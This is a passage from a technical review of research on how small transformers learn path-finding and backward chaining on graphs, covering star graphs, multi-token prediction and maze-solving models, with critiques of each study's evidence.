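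1. Run the model on the input and record its activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, change the final position's attention weights one at a time, first to zero and then to the largest weight in the row. If either change lowers the logit of the model's original answer by more than 0.4, count the operation as important.
3. Make the same changes in all the earlier layers. An operation is important here if changing it lowers that logit by more than 0.4, or if it shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √w/20, where w is the width of the model.
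4. Find out what each important operation depends on. Replace one node label in the input with a label that doesn't occur in the graph, or erase the code for one position, and check whether the match between query and key changes by more than √w/10. Perturbing the query and the key separately reveals which of the two positions held the information.
5. Chain the operations together from the first layer upward. At the outset, a position holds only its own label and place in the input. An operation is explainable if both positions already hold everything it depends on, and the receiving position then holds the combined information. Discard any operation that has no explainable route to the output.

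Steps 2 and 3 raise the weights because, in some layers, a position attends strongly to every token except one, and the low weight carries the information. Setting that weight to zero would change very little.

In step 4, the researchers freeze the attention weights of the earlier layers, so that any change in the match comes from the information itself and not from a change in where those layers attend. This makes the method more informative than blocking attention, because it shows what information an operation uses as well as whether the operation matters.

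The method also takes a lot of compute. By the paper's formula, a single input requires L × n² × F forward passes, where L is the number of layers, n the number of tokens and F the number of features to perturb. With six layers and 128 tokens, that is 98,304 passes for each feature. The method suits small models but would be impractical on a large one without major shortcuts.

The thresholds are a weaker point. The paper reports results for only one setting of them. When step 2 finds no operation above the threshold, the method takes the ones with the largest effect, so for every input it treats some operations as important, however small their effects.

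### Merging sets of nodes

Saparov and colleagues propose an algorithm that merges paths at every node in parallel. Each node's position stores a set of other nodes, either those the node can reach or those that can reach it. In every layer, each position looks up a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own.

Suppose the path to the goal is 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9, and the start, 1, has another child, 10, that leads elsewhere. (The labels in the real puzzles are shuffled.) Node 9 collects the nodes that can reach it:

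- After layer 1 it holds 8, its parent.
- In layer 2 it copies from node 8, which holds 7, and now has 7 and 8.
- In layer 3 it copies from node 7, which holds 5 and 6, and now has 5 to 8.
- In layer 4 it copies from node 5, which holds 1 to 4, and has reached the start.

The distance covered doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 because all the other nodes have been collecting at the same time. The main climb in the tree model would have covered three edges by this point. The drawback of doubling is that the network does a lot of work at nodes that turn out to be irrelevant, including those beyond node 10.

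One model, trained up to d = 20, follows this pattern closely. The researchers took 100 graphs with d = 9 and counted which nodes on the path copied from which. In this model, a node copied mostly from the node one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before in layer 3, and four steps before in layer 4. These distances match the example exactly, and they mean that the model searches backward from the goal.

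The pattern is less consistent in the model trained up to d = 12, where layers 1 and 4 look like backward search and layers 2 and 3 look like forward search. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights, but the two models also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't separate the two possible causes.

Neither model always doubles. A merge is "maximal" if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the model trained up to d = 20, the share of maximal merges on balanced graphs ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. The paper's explanation is that training doesn't reward full doubling, because the depths in the data don't line up with powers of two and the model has more layers than it needs. This would also account for the failure beyond d = 14. A model that always merged the largest sets would cover 16 edges after five layers whatever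 its training depths, but one that merges just enough for d = 12 need not reach much further. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for instance by penalising small merges during training.

### What counts as an explained input

To measure how often the models use path merging, Saparov and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 new inputs for each trained model, made up of 100 naive graphs and, for each d from 1 to 19, 100 balanced graphs. They sorted the operations into merges and copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that node's token in the first layer to the final position in the last layer.

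For the model trained up to d = 20, the share of explained inputs is between 0.92 and 0.99. For a network with random weights, it is 0.05 on naive graphs and at d = 1, and zero everywhere else. The paper therefore calls the method highly specific.

However, the figures for the models that fail tell a different story:

| Trained on | Balanced test graphs | Accuracy | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
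| Naive graphs | d = 5 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Naive graphs | d = 8 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Balanced graphs, d up to 12 | d = 17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Balanced graphs, d up to 12 | d = 19 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Balanced graphs, d up to 20 | d = 19 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the model gets about 26 of every 100 puzzles right, and the method finds path merging in 88. If the two samples are alike, at least 62 of every 100 inputs are "explained" by path merging but answered wrongly, and a correct algorithm can't have produced those answers.

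This has two possible explanations. The merges may really bring the whole path to the final position, but the model may then fail to pick the right node from it, a step that the definition of an explained input doesn't cover. Or the definition may be so loose that any trained network with orderly attention contains enough merges to satisfy it. Comparison with the untrained network can't distinguish these possibilities, because that network's attention isn't orderly. Trained networks that get the puzzles wrong are a much better control, and they mostly satisfy the definition.

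The share of maximal merges is also inconclusive. It drops from 0.47 to 0.23 in the naive-trained model where accuracy collapses, but in the model trained up to d = 12 it stays near 0.8 even at depths where accuracy is at chance.

The opposite mismatch also occurs at d = 1, where the model trained up to d = 12 is right essentially every time but the method explains only 76% of its inputs. Either the method misses some merges or the model solves many of these easy puzzles in another way.

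Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside path merging on some inputs. Their method would probably not detect them, because it discards operations that don't fit the two categories and checks only whether a series of merges exists, not whether those merges are enough to produce the answer. It also changes one attention weight at a time, so it can miss any operation that has a backup elsewhere.

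In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. For a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, they proved that if the network treats all node labels alike, its weights split into exactly two parts. One part combines information only between neighbours and computes which nodes can reach each other. The other predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many edges, regardless of where those edges go. A one-layer model trained on random eight-node graphs contained both parts.

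The second part can go unnoticed on familiar data. Ordinary two-layer transformers got nearly all random 20-node graphs completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate clusters. If the path-finding models did something similar, its influence would be spread over many positions, so cutting one attention weight might never lower the logit by 0.4. Even if a single weight did cross that threshold, the analysis would discard the operation because it would be neither a merge nor a relevant copy.

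A further experiment could cut every operation except the merges and measure how much accuracy remains, as causal scrubbing does. Another could edit a stored set, for instance by replacing the set at node 5 in the example above with one that leads back to 10 instead of 2. If the model then stepped to 10, that would show that its first step depends on the merged set as the algorithm requires. So far, there is good evidence that these models merge sets of nodes and that some of the merges affect the output, but not that path merging produces nearly all the correct answers.

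### Larger graphs, larger models and written-out search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* takes its title from its results on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs with maximum sizes from 8 to 50 nodes, using 14 random starting points for each size. The share of runs that had reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased.

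This result applies only to a fixed amount of training. The six-layer model described above succeeded on graphs with 41 nodes, but it had seen 883 million examples, nearly four times as many, in larger batches. The experiment therefore shows that learning gets much harder as graphs get larger, but it doesn't identify a size at which learning becomes impossible.

Larger models didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers compared models of 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, with four runs of each. The larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to go from the plateau to a full solution had no clear relation to size. The paper concludes that scale alone won't produce robust search. That is a big extrapolation from models of at most 60.4 million parameters, and the paper acknowledges that search could emerge at much larger scales.

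They repeated the scaling experiments on models closer to current language models, with a causal mask and a different position encoding, and found the same difficulties. They did not report the five-step analysis for these models, so the evidence for path merging comes only from networks without a mask. This matters because, with a mask, parallel merging at every node would depend on edge order.

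In another version of the task, each edge became a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the model had to name the next step in a proof. Each edge took about a dozen tokens instead of three. Training went much as before, with more difficulty on larger graphs. This shows that the problem isn't limited to lists of numbers, but it is little evidence about models that already know English, since these were small models trained from scratch on made-up words.

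Search should be easier for a model that can write down its steps. Saparov and colleagues tried two formats for this. One was depth-first search, in which the model follows a branch to its end, then backtracks and tries another. The model has to predict the next node in the record of this search. A three-layer model learned the task at every graph size they tried, but needed more training as the graphs grew. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

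In the other format, selection-inference, the model alternates between selecting a visited node that still has an unvisited child and naming one of that node's unvisited children. Four-layer models also struggled as the graphs grew. They were good at selecting the node but poor at naming the child.

That last detail suggests that search is only part of the problem. Naming an unvisited child requires no look-ahead. The model only has to find an edge that starts at a given node and check that its other end isn't on the list of visited nodes. If small transformers have trouble learning this on large graphs, part of their trouble with path-finding probably comes from picking the right edge out of a long input, whatever the depth of the search.

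### What depth makes possible

Ma and Sojoudi approach the question from the other side, by writing down weights that work. Their horizon of 1 + 2^(L−3) edges, which they back with computer-checked proofs, comes to 2 edges for three layers, 9 for six and 33 for eight. The horizon is the greatest distance at which the model can tell that a child of the current node leads to the goal. With six layers it works like this:

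- Layer 1 writes both ends of each edge, and the goal, to that edge's position.
- Layer 2 adds the children of each end, so the stored sets now extend one edge.
- Layers 3, 4 and 5 look up the set of every node already collected and add it, which extends the sets to two, four and eight edges.
- Layer 6 checks which unvisited children of the current node have the goal in their set.

The step from the current node to its child adds one edge to the eight. If no child qualifies, the model falls back on ordinary depth-first search.

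The middle layers perform path merging without waste, so the proof shows that a transformer can fully carry out the algorithm Saparov and colleagues describe, for any graph up to a chosen size. A graph of 50 nodes, built in the balanced way, has a d of at most 24, well within the horizon of eight layers. A shortage of layers therefore can't explain why training failed on large graphs, but a shortage of width might, since the construction needs about 19 numbers per node at each position.

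Training may never produce these weights, and a trained model that reaches the same distance may use another method. The construction also relies on unmasked attention, attention scores that are added up without being normalised to one, and a special marker on every third position. Its sets are counts of paths, which can grow very large, and the precision that the proof allows for doubles with each added layer. Ma and Sojoudi's training result covers only a two-layer model with a fixed first layer, and that model learns depth-first search with no look-ahead beyond the next move.

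A model can also succeed beyond the horizon. The six-layer model of Saparov and colleagues scored 0.97 at d = 20, more than twice the nine edges that the construction guarantees. It may get further by using its layers more efficiently, as it seems to do when it covers two edges by layer 2, or by using some regularity of the balanced graphs. Even when the goal is within the horizon, the model may not take the shortest route. If the current node has edges to both the goal and another node that leads to the goal, both count as good choices, and the model may take the longer route.

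Establishing a ceiling requires a proof that no weights can do better, and Ye and colleagues have one for connectivity in their simplified transformer. With L layers, the model can be right on every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart, but with non-negative weights it can't be right on every graph with distances of 3^L + 1. The distance triples with each layer because edges here have no direction. If each node holds information about its surroundings up to distance r, a layer can copy information between nodes whose surroundings overlap. These nodes can be up to 2r apart, so each node's information then extends to distance 3r.

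Here the trained models did reach the limit, even though the researchers had not forced the weights to be non-negative. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. The task is simpler than path-finding because the model only has to output whether two nodes are connected, without choosing a step.

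Whether a model relied on the real algorithm or on counting edges depended on its training data. The algorithm misses connections between nodes that are too far apart for the network, and the only way to reduce the error on those pairs is to guess from the number of edges. When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with such pairs, the one-layer model relied almost entirely on the algorithm, and ordinary two-layer transformers began to solve the separate chains. Training graphs could also be too easy. A one-layer model that could in principle handle three edges failed to generalise to longer distances after training only on distances of up to two.

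## Training experiments on when backward chaining forms

The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues and the graph models of Saparov and colleagues learned to work backward from the goal, at least in part. Other small transformers fail at puzzles that look easier. To find out why, researchers change the training instead of the activations. They keep the same puzzle and network but change what the network has to predict or the input it gets during training. If the ability then appears, the change caused it. These experiments don't show what the trained network computes, and most of the studies examine that only through weights and attention patterns.

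### The star-graph failure

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token in a training text from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output. In a star graph with the chains P → K → R → B and P → T → M → H, where the goal is H, the network must predict T after P, M after T, and H after M. For the last two predictions, it only has to find the edge that starts at the latest node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but stopped when its trainer gave an involuntary cue.

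The cheat works on every training example, however many there are, so the network learns it early. From then on, its only errors are on T, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the indecipherable token. To get T right, the network has to go from H to M and then from M to T, but learning the first lookup alone doesn't lower the loss, because the cheat already predicts M perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the network therefore has to find both lookups together. If each lookup could be any of ten operations, there are 100 combinations, only one of which is right, and each further node in the chain multiplies the number by ten.

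Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba (which isn't a transformer) on 200,000 star graphs of one shape with shuffled labels. The networks fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as random guessing among the chains would. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports the same failure even with two chains of five nodes each (d = 4 by Saparov and colleagues' count). To confirm the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a random child of the start as the first step. The networks nearly always followed that chain to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

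Two changes to the training helped. The first was to have the networks write the path from the goal to the start. Even networks trained from scratch then solved the task, because each step was a single lookup. The second was "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier nodes with a dummy token, so the network has to predict the whole path from the prompt. Most networks trained this way couldn't fit even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graph shapes, networks learned the whole path, including the first step. In GPT-2 large, accuracy rose earlier for nodes nearer the goal, as one would expect if the network was learning to work backward.

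The cheat does harm, but it can't be the whole explanation. The models of Saparov and colleagues output only the first step, so they had no later steps to cheat on or get help from. That lack of help should have made the first step indecipherable, yet one of the models scored 1.00 on star graphs. It had no causal mask, and its training graphs had chains of many lengths.

Frydenlund attributes this success to small changes that break the task into subtasks. Varying the chain lengths would do this. When a chain has one node between start and goal, the network can find the first step with a single lookup from the goal. Once it has learned this, it needs only one more lookup for the next longer chain. The balanced graphs, with d spread evenly, offer the same progression. Bachmann and Nagarajan kept all graphs in an experiment the same size to rule out unfamiliar lengths as the cause of failure,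 but this also removed every easy case.

Frydenlund tested the idea on standard transformers with a causal mask. One method hides or replaces some of the correct earlier nodes during training. If T is hidden when the network has to predict M, the network can't follow the edge from T, but it can find M from H, which is the first half of the route to T. Masking made the task learnable, though less reliably as the chains grew longer and more numerous. Another method trains the network to rank the remaining nodes of the path above all other nodes, in path order. This worked better than two simpler ways of rewarding future nodes.

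These results considerably narrow the original claim. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the failure would extend to richer tasks such as writing stories, where an author may need to settle the backstory before the opening conflict. Frydenlund calls this conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The star graph task is unusual because every example is equally hard and every step after the first is trivial. Ordinary text mixes easy and hard cases, so there's little reason to expect a network trained on it to fail as completely.

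### Predicting several tokens at once

A less artificial remedy is multi-token prediction, which leading language models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use. The network gets several output heads on top of its last layer. (These are simple linear maps and have nothing to do with attention heads.) The first predicts the next token, the second the token after that, and so on up to k tokens ahead:

loss = −(1/N) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁ … xₜ)

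Here N is the length of the sequence, m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the probability from the m-th head. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. The correct earlier tokens stay visible throughout, so the first head can still use the cheat.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several tokens at once, then generated output using only the head that predicts the next token. On star graphs with two chains of five nodes, a 16-million-parameter network trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples. When trained with next-token prediction, the network stayed at chance level, 50%, at every amount of data they tried.

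Surprisingly, one extra token suffices when d is 4. The smaller example suggests a reason. After T, the second head has to predict H, which it can copy from the prompt. After P, the second head has to predict M, one lookup back from H, and the first head has to predict T, one lookup further back. The extra head therefore provides the kind of progression that Frydenlund describes, one lookup at a time. But the second head could also learn to predict M by going forward from the start, and then it would be less clear how this helps the first head predict T.

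To test whether multi-token prediction merely makes a model less likely to learn the cheat, Huang and colleagues built a second task from small binary trees. The path forks at every node before the goal, so knowing the previous node is never enough to predict the next. Next-token prediction began to work on this task and improved with more data and larger networks, which supports the view that the cheat causes its complete failure on star graphs. But multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, particularly with little data or a small network, so it must do more than block the cheat. The comparison is meaningful only when data or network size is limited, because a small tree has a limited number of labelled versions, and Huang and colleagues warn that a large network with enough data could memorise them all.

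They also tried two tasks without graphs. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. (One answer is (97 − 40) / (14 − 11).) In 3-SAT, it has to choose true or false for each of seven variables so that 45 conditions all hold. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
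| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The effect is very large on 3-SAT but under five points on Countdown. The Countdown figures are the best each model reached at any time in training, which makes small differences less trustworthy. The gains show that extra targets help when early tokens depend on later ones, but they aren't evidence of backward chaining, because neither task has a path to trace back from a goal. A 3-SAT puzzle with seven variables has only 128 possible answers, so a network might learn to compare whole answers instead of planning one.

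### One lookup in two layers

For the star graph, Huang and colleagues also worked out a circuit and proved how training can produce it. They used a very simplified transformer with two attention layers, no feed-forward networks, and separate coordinates for a token's identity and its position. The puzzles have two chains of three nodes. In one of them, the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal, 0, and the start, 3:

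| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The path is 3, 6, 0, so the hard step is 6. The network computes it at position 10.

1. In layer 1, every position copies from the position just before it. Position 10 receives the goal, 0, from position 9. Position 4, where the edge 6→0 ends, receives 6 from position 3.
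2. In layer 2, position 10 looks for the 0 it has received. It finds one at position 4 and copies what layer 1 stored there, which is 6.

The goal also appears at position 9, and a learned penalty keeps layer 2 from selecting that copy. Selecting it would have been harmless in this puzzle because position 8 also holds 6. The circuit does the same thing as the first two layers of the tree model, with layer 2 as the deduction head.

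In the simplified network, the second output head reads directly from layer 1. At position 10, the token two steps ahead is the goal, which is always at position 9, so the extra loss falls as soon as layer 1 attends one position back. Huang and colleagues assume that attention in layer 1 depends only on the distance between two positions. If layer 1 learns to attend one position back at position 10, it therefore does so everywhere, including at position 4, where this joins the edge's two tokens. The extra loss bypasses the untrained second layer, so that layer can't interfere. Once layer 1 is in place and frozen, layer 2 has only one lookup left to learn, and Huang and colleagues prove that it can learn this from the ordinary loss on the hard step.

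Under next-token prediction, layer 1 receives its gradient only through layer 2. At the start of training, layer 2 gives all ten positions equal weight, so the output is an average of what layer 1 moves to each position. The right answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list but never at position 9. Attending one step back from position 10 therefore makes 6 less probable, and the gradient pushes the network away from the attention pattern the task requires. An opposing effect at position 9 is only about a sixth as strong.

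This explanation is incomplete because the calculation covers only the first moment of training and only the loss on the hard step. Next-token prediction also trains the network on the following step, whose target is the goal. In the simplified set-up, the goal is still at position 9 at that step, so this part of the loss, which the proof omits, pushes layer 1 towards attending one position back. Even so, the small network did fail when Huang and colleagues trained it on next tokens.

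The circuit also solves only the hard step. After the network writes 6, the same two lookups produce 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues derive this result, but they also state that the total loss nearly vanishes for these weights, which contradicts it. They prove only that the gradient vanishes, so training doesn't push the weights away from this arrangement.

A more basic limit of the proof is that its three-node chains require no look-ahead. Saparov and colleagues would assign these chains a d of 2, but the only later step is the goal, which the prompt supplies. The answer is the goal's parent, so the network can find it without computing a later step. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of how deep a plan language models can discover, tests star graphs only at depths of 3 or more. The proof explains how a transformer can learn one step of backward chaining, but not how it learns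 to repeat the step.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a standard transformer with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and 25 million parameters. They trained it on a million star graphs, each with five chains of five nodes. Trained with next-token prediction, the model solved 97% of the training graphs but only 20% of the test graphs, which is chance for five chains. Trained with three-token prediction, it solved all the graphs in both sets. On the hard step, the next-token model attended mostly to the start, in layers 7 and 8, while the three-token model attended mostly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4.

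Their claim that this perfectly corroborates the theory is too strong, because the evidence is correlational, an attention map averaged over all heads and 544 examples. A backward climb has to begin with attention to the goal, but the map doesn't show that the network goes on to the goal's parent and grandparent. The circuit also can't be quite the same. In these prompts the goal no longer comes right before the position where the network makes the hard choice, and three-token prediction never has the goal as a target at that position, because the goal is four steps away. The goal swaps that Sheshadri and colleagues used on the tree model could settle the matter, as could replacing the goal's parent partway through the climb.

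### Writing the backward path first

A network that is allowed to write out intermediate steps can spread the search from goal to root over several forward passes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* proves that a transformer with just one layer learns to do this on trees.

A single attention head is enough to produce the path from the goal to the root. At each step, it finds the edge that ends at the latest node, and the network outputs that edge's parent. To produce the path from the root to the goal, the network first writes the whole backward path and then reverses it, which requires two heads. One finds the next node, while the other tracks the stage and switches direction when the network reaches the root. The proof follows gradient descent through several phases until the heads perform these two functions, and it also shows that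 the trained network works on trees that weren't in the training data.

None of this is look-ahead, because each forward pass does only one lookup and writes the result into the text, where the next pass can read it. By the time the network writes the first step from the root, its output already contains the node for that step.

The task is also much easier to learn when the training text contains the backward path, because each lookup then has its own target. Bachmann and Nagarajan got the same benefit by reversing the star-graph path. A network trained only on the forward path has to discover the intermediate lookups without ever seeing them in the right order.

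### One graph stored in the weights

All the networks so far received a new graph in every prompt. If the graph stays the same throughout training, a network can learn it and needs no edge list in the prompt. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained transformers on paths through one directed graph of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training text gave a start, a goal and then a path between them, and the test used new start-goal pairs.

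A simple rule solves this task. Among the nodes that the current node has an edge to, choose one from which the goal is reachable. Wang and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can store both parts of the rule in its weights:

score of k = A(current node, k) + R(goal, k)

A is a table of edges, and R is a table of which nodes lead to which goals. The network picks the candidate node with high values in both. It looks up these two values for each candidate without computing any intermediate steps of the path.

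They also prove, for a simplified network, that training fills in R only from what the training paths directly show. Suppose the network has trained on the paths 9→8→3→5 and 1→2→3, which show that 8 and 3 lead to 5 and that 2 leads to 3. Now it has to get from 1 to 5, and 1 has a second child, 6, which leads elsewhere. A person would combine the two paths and go through 2. But no training path to 5 went through 2, so training only ever lowered the score of 2 when 5 was the goal, and the network has not learned to favor 2 over 6.

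The trained networks behaved accordingly. In one-layer models, almost all attention went to the goal token. The weights corresponding to A closely matched the real edges when the vectors were long enough for the graph. In the weights corresponding to R, pairs that were connected but never seen together in training scored about the same as unconnected pairs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* that accuracy was above 90% when the training paths had linked the start or one of its children to the goal, and about 60% when the link was one step further away. Networks with six layers and six heads had the same weakness.

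Wang and colleagues didn't alter any activations, so their evidence isn't causal in the way evidence from a patching experiment is. It is still fairly convincing, because the theory predicted in advance which pairs would fail, and a network that searched the graph would have had no special trouble with those pairs.

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, also used a single fixed graph but described the stored information as distances. They reduced the network to one attention layer and found that it attended mainly to the goal and the current node. They then added the vectors that the layer computes for these two tokens and chose the node whose vector best matched the sum. This procedure found a correct path for 99.8% of 500 new pairs, compared with 99.6% for the full network. On 2,000 pairs, more than three quarters of its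 paths were identical to the network's.

The further a node is from the goal, the less closely its vector matches the goal's, so the network tends to step to the candidate that seems closest. This would explain why it prefers short paths. The formula has the same form as the one in *ALPINE*, with one term for the current node and one for the goal. The main difference is that R is now a graded measure of closeness instead of a yes-or-no value.

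This evidence is closer to causal. The shortened procedure uses the network's own weights and discards the rest of the computation, which is similar to removing every other part and finding that the network still performs well. Agreement on whole paths is also stronger evidence than accuracy, because a pair of nodes often has several correct paths. The claim about distance is weaker because it rests on a correlation. Khona and colleagues didn't move a node's vector closer to the goal's to see whether the network would then step to that node.

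Multi-token prediction also helps with a fixed graph, but through a different mechanism. In the networks of Zhong and colleagues, an extra layer learns the edges of the graph as it turns the prediction for the next node into a prediction for the one after it. In the earlier training path 9→8→3→5, node 3 comes two steps after 9. If the network underestimates the probability of 3 at that position, training raises the score of every node with an edge to 3, including 2. The network thus learns that 2 leads to 5, although no training path to 5 went through 2.

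As a side effect, the same correction makes it look as if there were an edge from 9 to 2. Zhong and colleagues find that the benefit outweighs this error. They support this with proofs for a simplified network, better accuracy in trained networks, and learned weights that come to resemble the table of edges. None of this evidence involves changing activations. The same training objective thus produces a lookup circuit when the graph is in the prompt and a better table of edges when the graph is in the weights.

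Models can also store the star graph in this way. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) trains models on the individual edges of one fixed star and on the paths to some of its leaves, then asks for the paths to the remaining leaves without giving an edge list. The title's claim that models memorize geometrically is more consistent with the distances reported by Khona and colleagues than with models storing a plain list of edges.

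In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, each prompt lists the edges of a small graph taken from one larger backbone graph. With a backbone of 10 nodes, the models memorised the backbone first. Early in training, they could find every path in it given only a start and a goal, and they gradually learned to use only the edges in the prompt. With a backbone of 50 nodes, the models took longer to memorise it and learned to follow the prompt sooner, but they still sometimes used backbone edges that were not in the prompt.

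These last behavioural results are good evidence that the models relied on memory, because the missing edges could not be recovered from the prompt alone. The account of the mechanism is less certain because it comes from circuit tracing, whose estimates remain correlational until someone changes the traced parts of the model and checks the effect.

### Distances in a new graph

Networks can also estimate distances in new graphs. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, with new labels and a new edge order each time. The models gave a correct answer for 99.42% of the test graphs, none of which were in the training data. One-layer models couldn't learn the task.

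Cohen and colleagues propose that the first layer encodes each edge's location as a vector, with similar vectors for edges that are close together in the graph. In the second layer, at least one head attends to the edges that touch the current node, and another attends to those that touch the goal. The model then chooses the edge at the current node that is nearest to an edge at the goal.

The locations resemble coordinates from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through matrices. To compute these coordinates, one builds the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if their edges share an endpoint. One then forms the matrix D − A, where D contains each node's number of neighbours and A marks which nodes are connected, and rescales it so that nodes with many neighbours don't dominate. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero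 eigenvalues serve as coordinates because they change little between neighbouring nodes. The distances between edges in the models' first layer had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.93 with the distances in these coordinates, where 1 is a perfect match.

This evidence is correlational, and the distances were averaged over 100 relabelled and reshuffled versions of each graph. With a causal mask, the representation of an edge early in the list can't depend on later edges, so the match in a single forward pass may be looser. Cohen and colleagues also wrote the procedure as a separate algorithm, without the network, and it solved 99.32% of the test set. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs, but they had to add more for the others, and it isn't clear that the network can adjust in the same way. Two methods that are both right more than 99% of the time will agree on almost every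 graph, however differently they work, so it would be more informative to know whether they fail on the same graphs.

The best evidence comes from a prediction that Cohen and colleagues tested by retraining. A graph of 10 nodes has at most 45 edges, so the matrix can have up to 45 rows, and they reasoned that a network needs vectors with more than 45 entries to represent it. Networks with a width of 64 or more learned the task, and one with a width of 32 didn't. The narrow network succeeded when they limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges and failed again at 35. These results fit the theory, but a network that stored the edges in some other way might run out of room at the same point.

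If the account is right, these networks don't chain backward, and it is debatable whether they look ahead. They represent how far each option is from the goal, which is a fact about the rest of the route, but they don't work out the nodes in between. To test whether a network's choice depends on these distances, one could edit the location of one distant edge so that a wrong branch seems closer to the goal, then check whether the network takes that branch.

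### What decides which algorithm forms

The most important factor is whether the graph changes between examples. Memorising a table of edges and reachable goals helps only if the same graph recurs. New labels in every prompt make such a table useless, and all the networks that show good signs of backward chaining trained on prompts of this kind. The backbone experiments suggest that networks memorise whatever is small enough, even when the prompt contains all the information they need.

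The networks that failed on star graphs saw a new graph in each prompt, but they also needed training targets that reward part of the chain. Reversed paths, hidden nodes, extra tokens and chains of different lengths all provide these. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues learned from ordinary next-token prediction with no special measures, but its trees had paths of many lengths and forks partway down. A fork near the goal takes only one or two lookups to resolve, so the data already included easy cases.

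The shape of the graph and the number of layers probably matter as well. Going back from the goal is unambiguous in a tree or a star graph, but in the undirected graphs of Cohen and colleagues, a node can have many neighbours, any of which might be on the shortest path. A two-layer network can also do only one lookup after the layer that joins the edges, and some of the paths had nine edges, so it has to use something other than tracing the path back step by step.

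The studies differ in several of these factors at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The two-layer networks that estimate distances differ from the six-layer tree model in depth, edge direction and whether the path has to be the shortest. An experiment could separate the causes by training the same network on one graph, on a thousand graphs and on a new graph every time, with next-token and multi-token prediction in each case. It would then replace the network's internal representation of the goal's parent with that of another node. This should change the first step of a network that chains backward, while a network that reads the answer from a table shouldn't have such a representation.

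## Maze maps tested by switching features on and off

A maze map is a set of yes-or-no facts about which neighbouring cells connect, so researchers can edit one of these facts inside a transformer and see whether its route changes.

### Reading the walls with probes

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a linear probe for each cell and direction to predict whether there is a wall on that side of the cell, using the vector at the token that opens the path. In their best model, with 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, the probes were most accurate at the second layer, averaging above 90%. Some of these predictions are trivial because the outer walls are always there, but in a 6 by 6 maze those walls account for only 24 of the 144 probes, too few to explain the average.

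The map became clearer during training as the model got better at solving mazes, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues call "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the model uses it. Other results are evidence against this. Some of their models solved mazes well although the probes found no clear map in them. The best model reached the target in 99.2% of 6 by 6 mazes with forks, but its path stayed within the walls in only 84.0%.

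The paper reports no attempt to edit the map. Spies and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, later wrote that intervening on features found with probes had been difficult in that study. They say its workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), did not isolate any causal features.

### How two models store a connection

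Spies and colleagues trained new models on loop-free mazes within a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each puzzle has one solution. The training data contained complete mazes of 5 by 5 cells and sparser ones of 6 by 6. From a large set of models, the researchers picked the best one for each of two ways of representing the order of the tokens:

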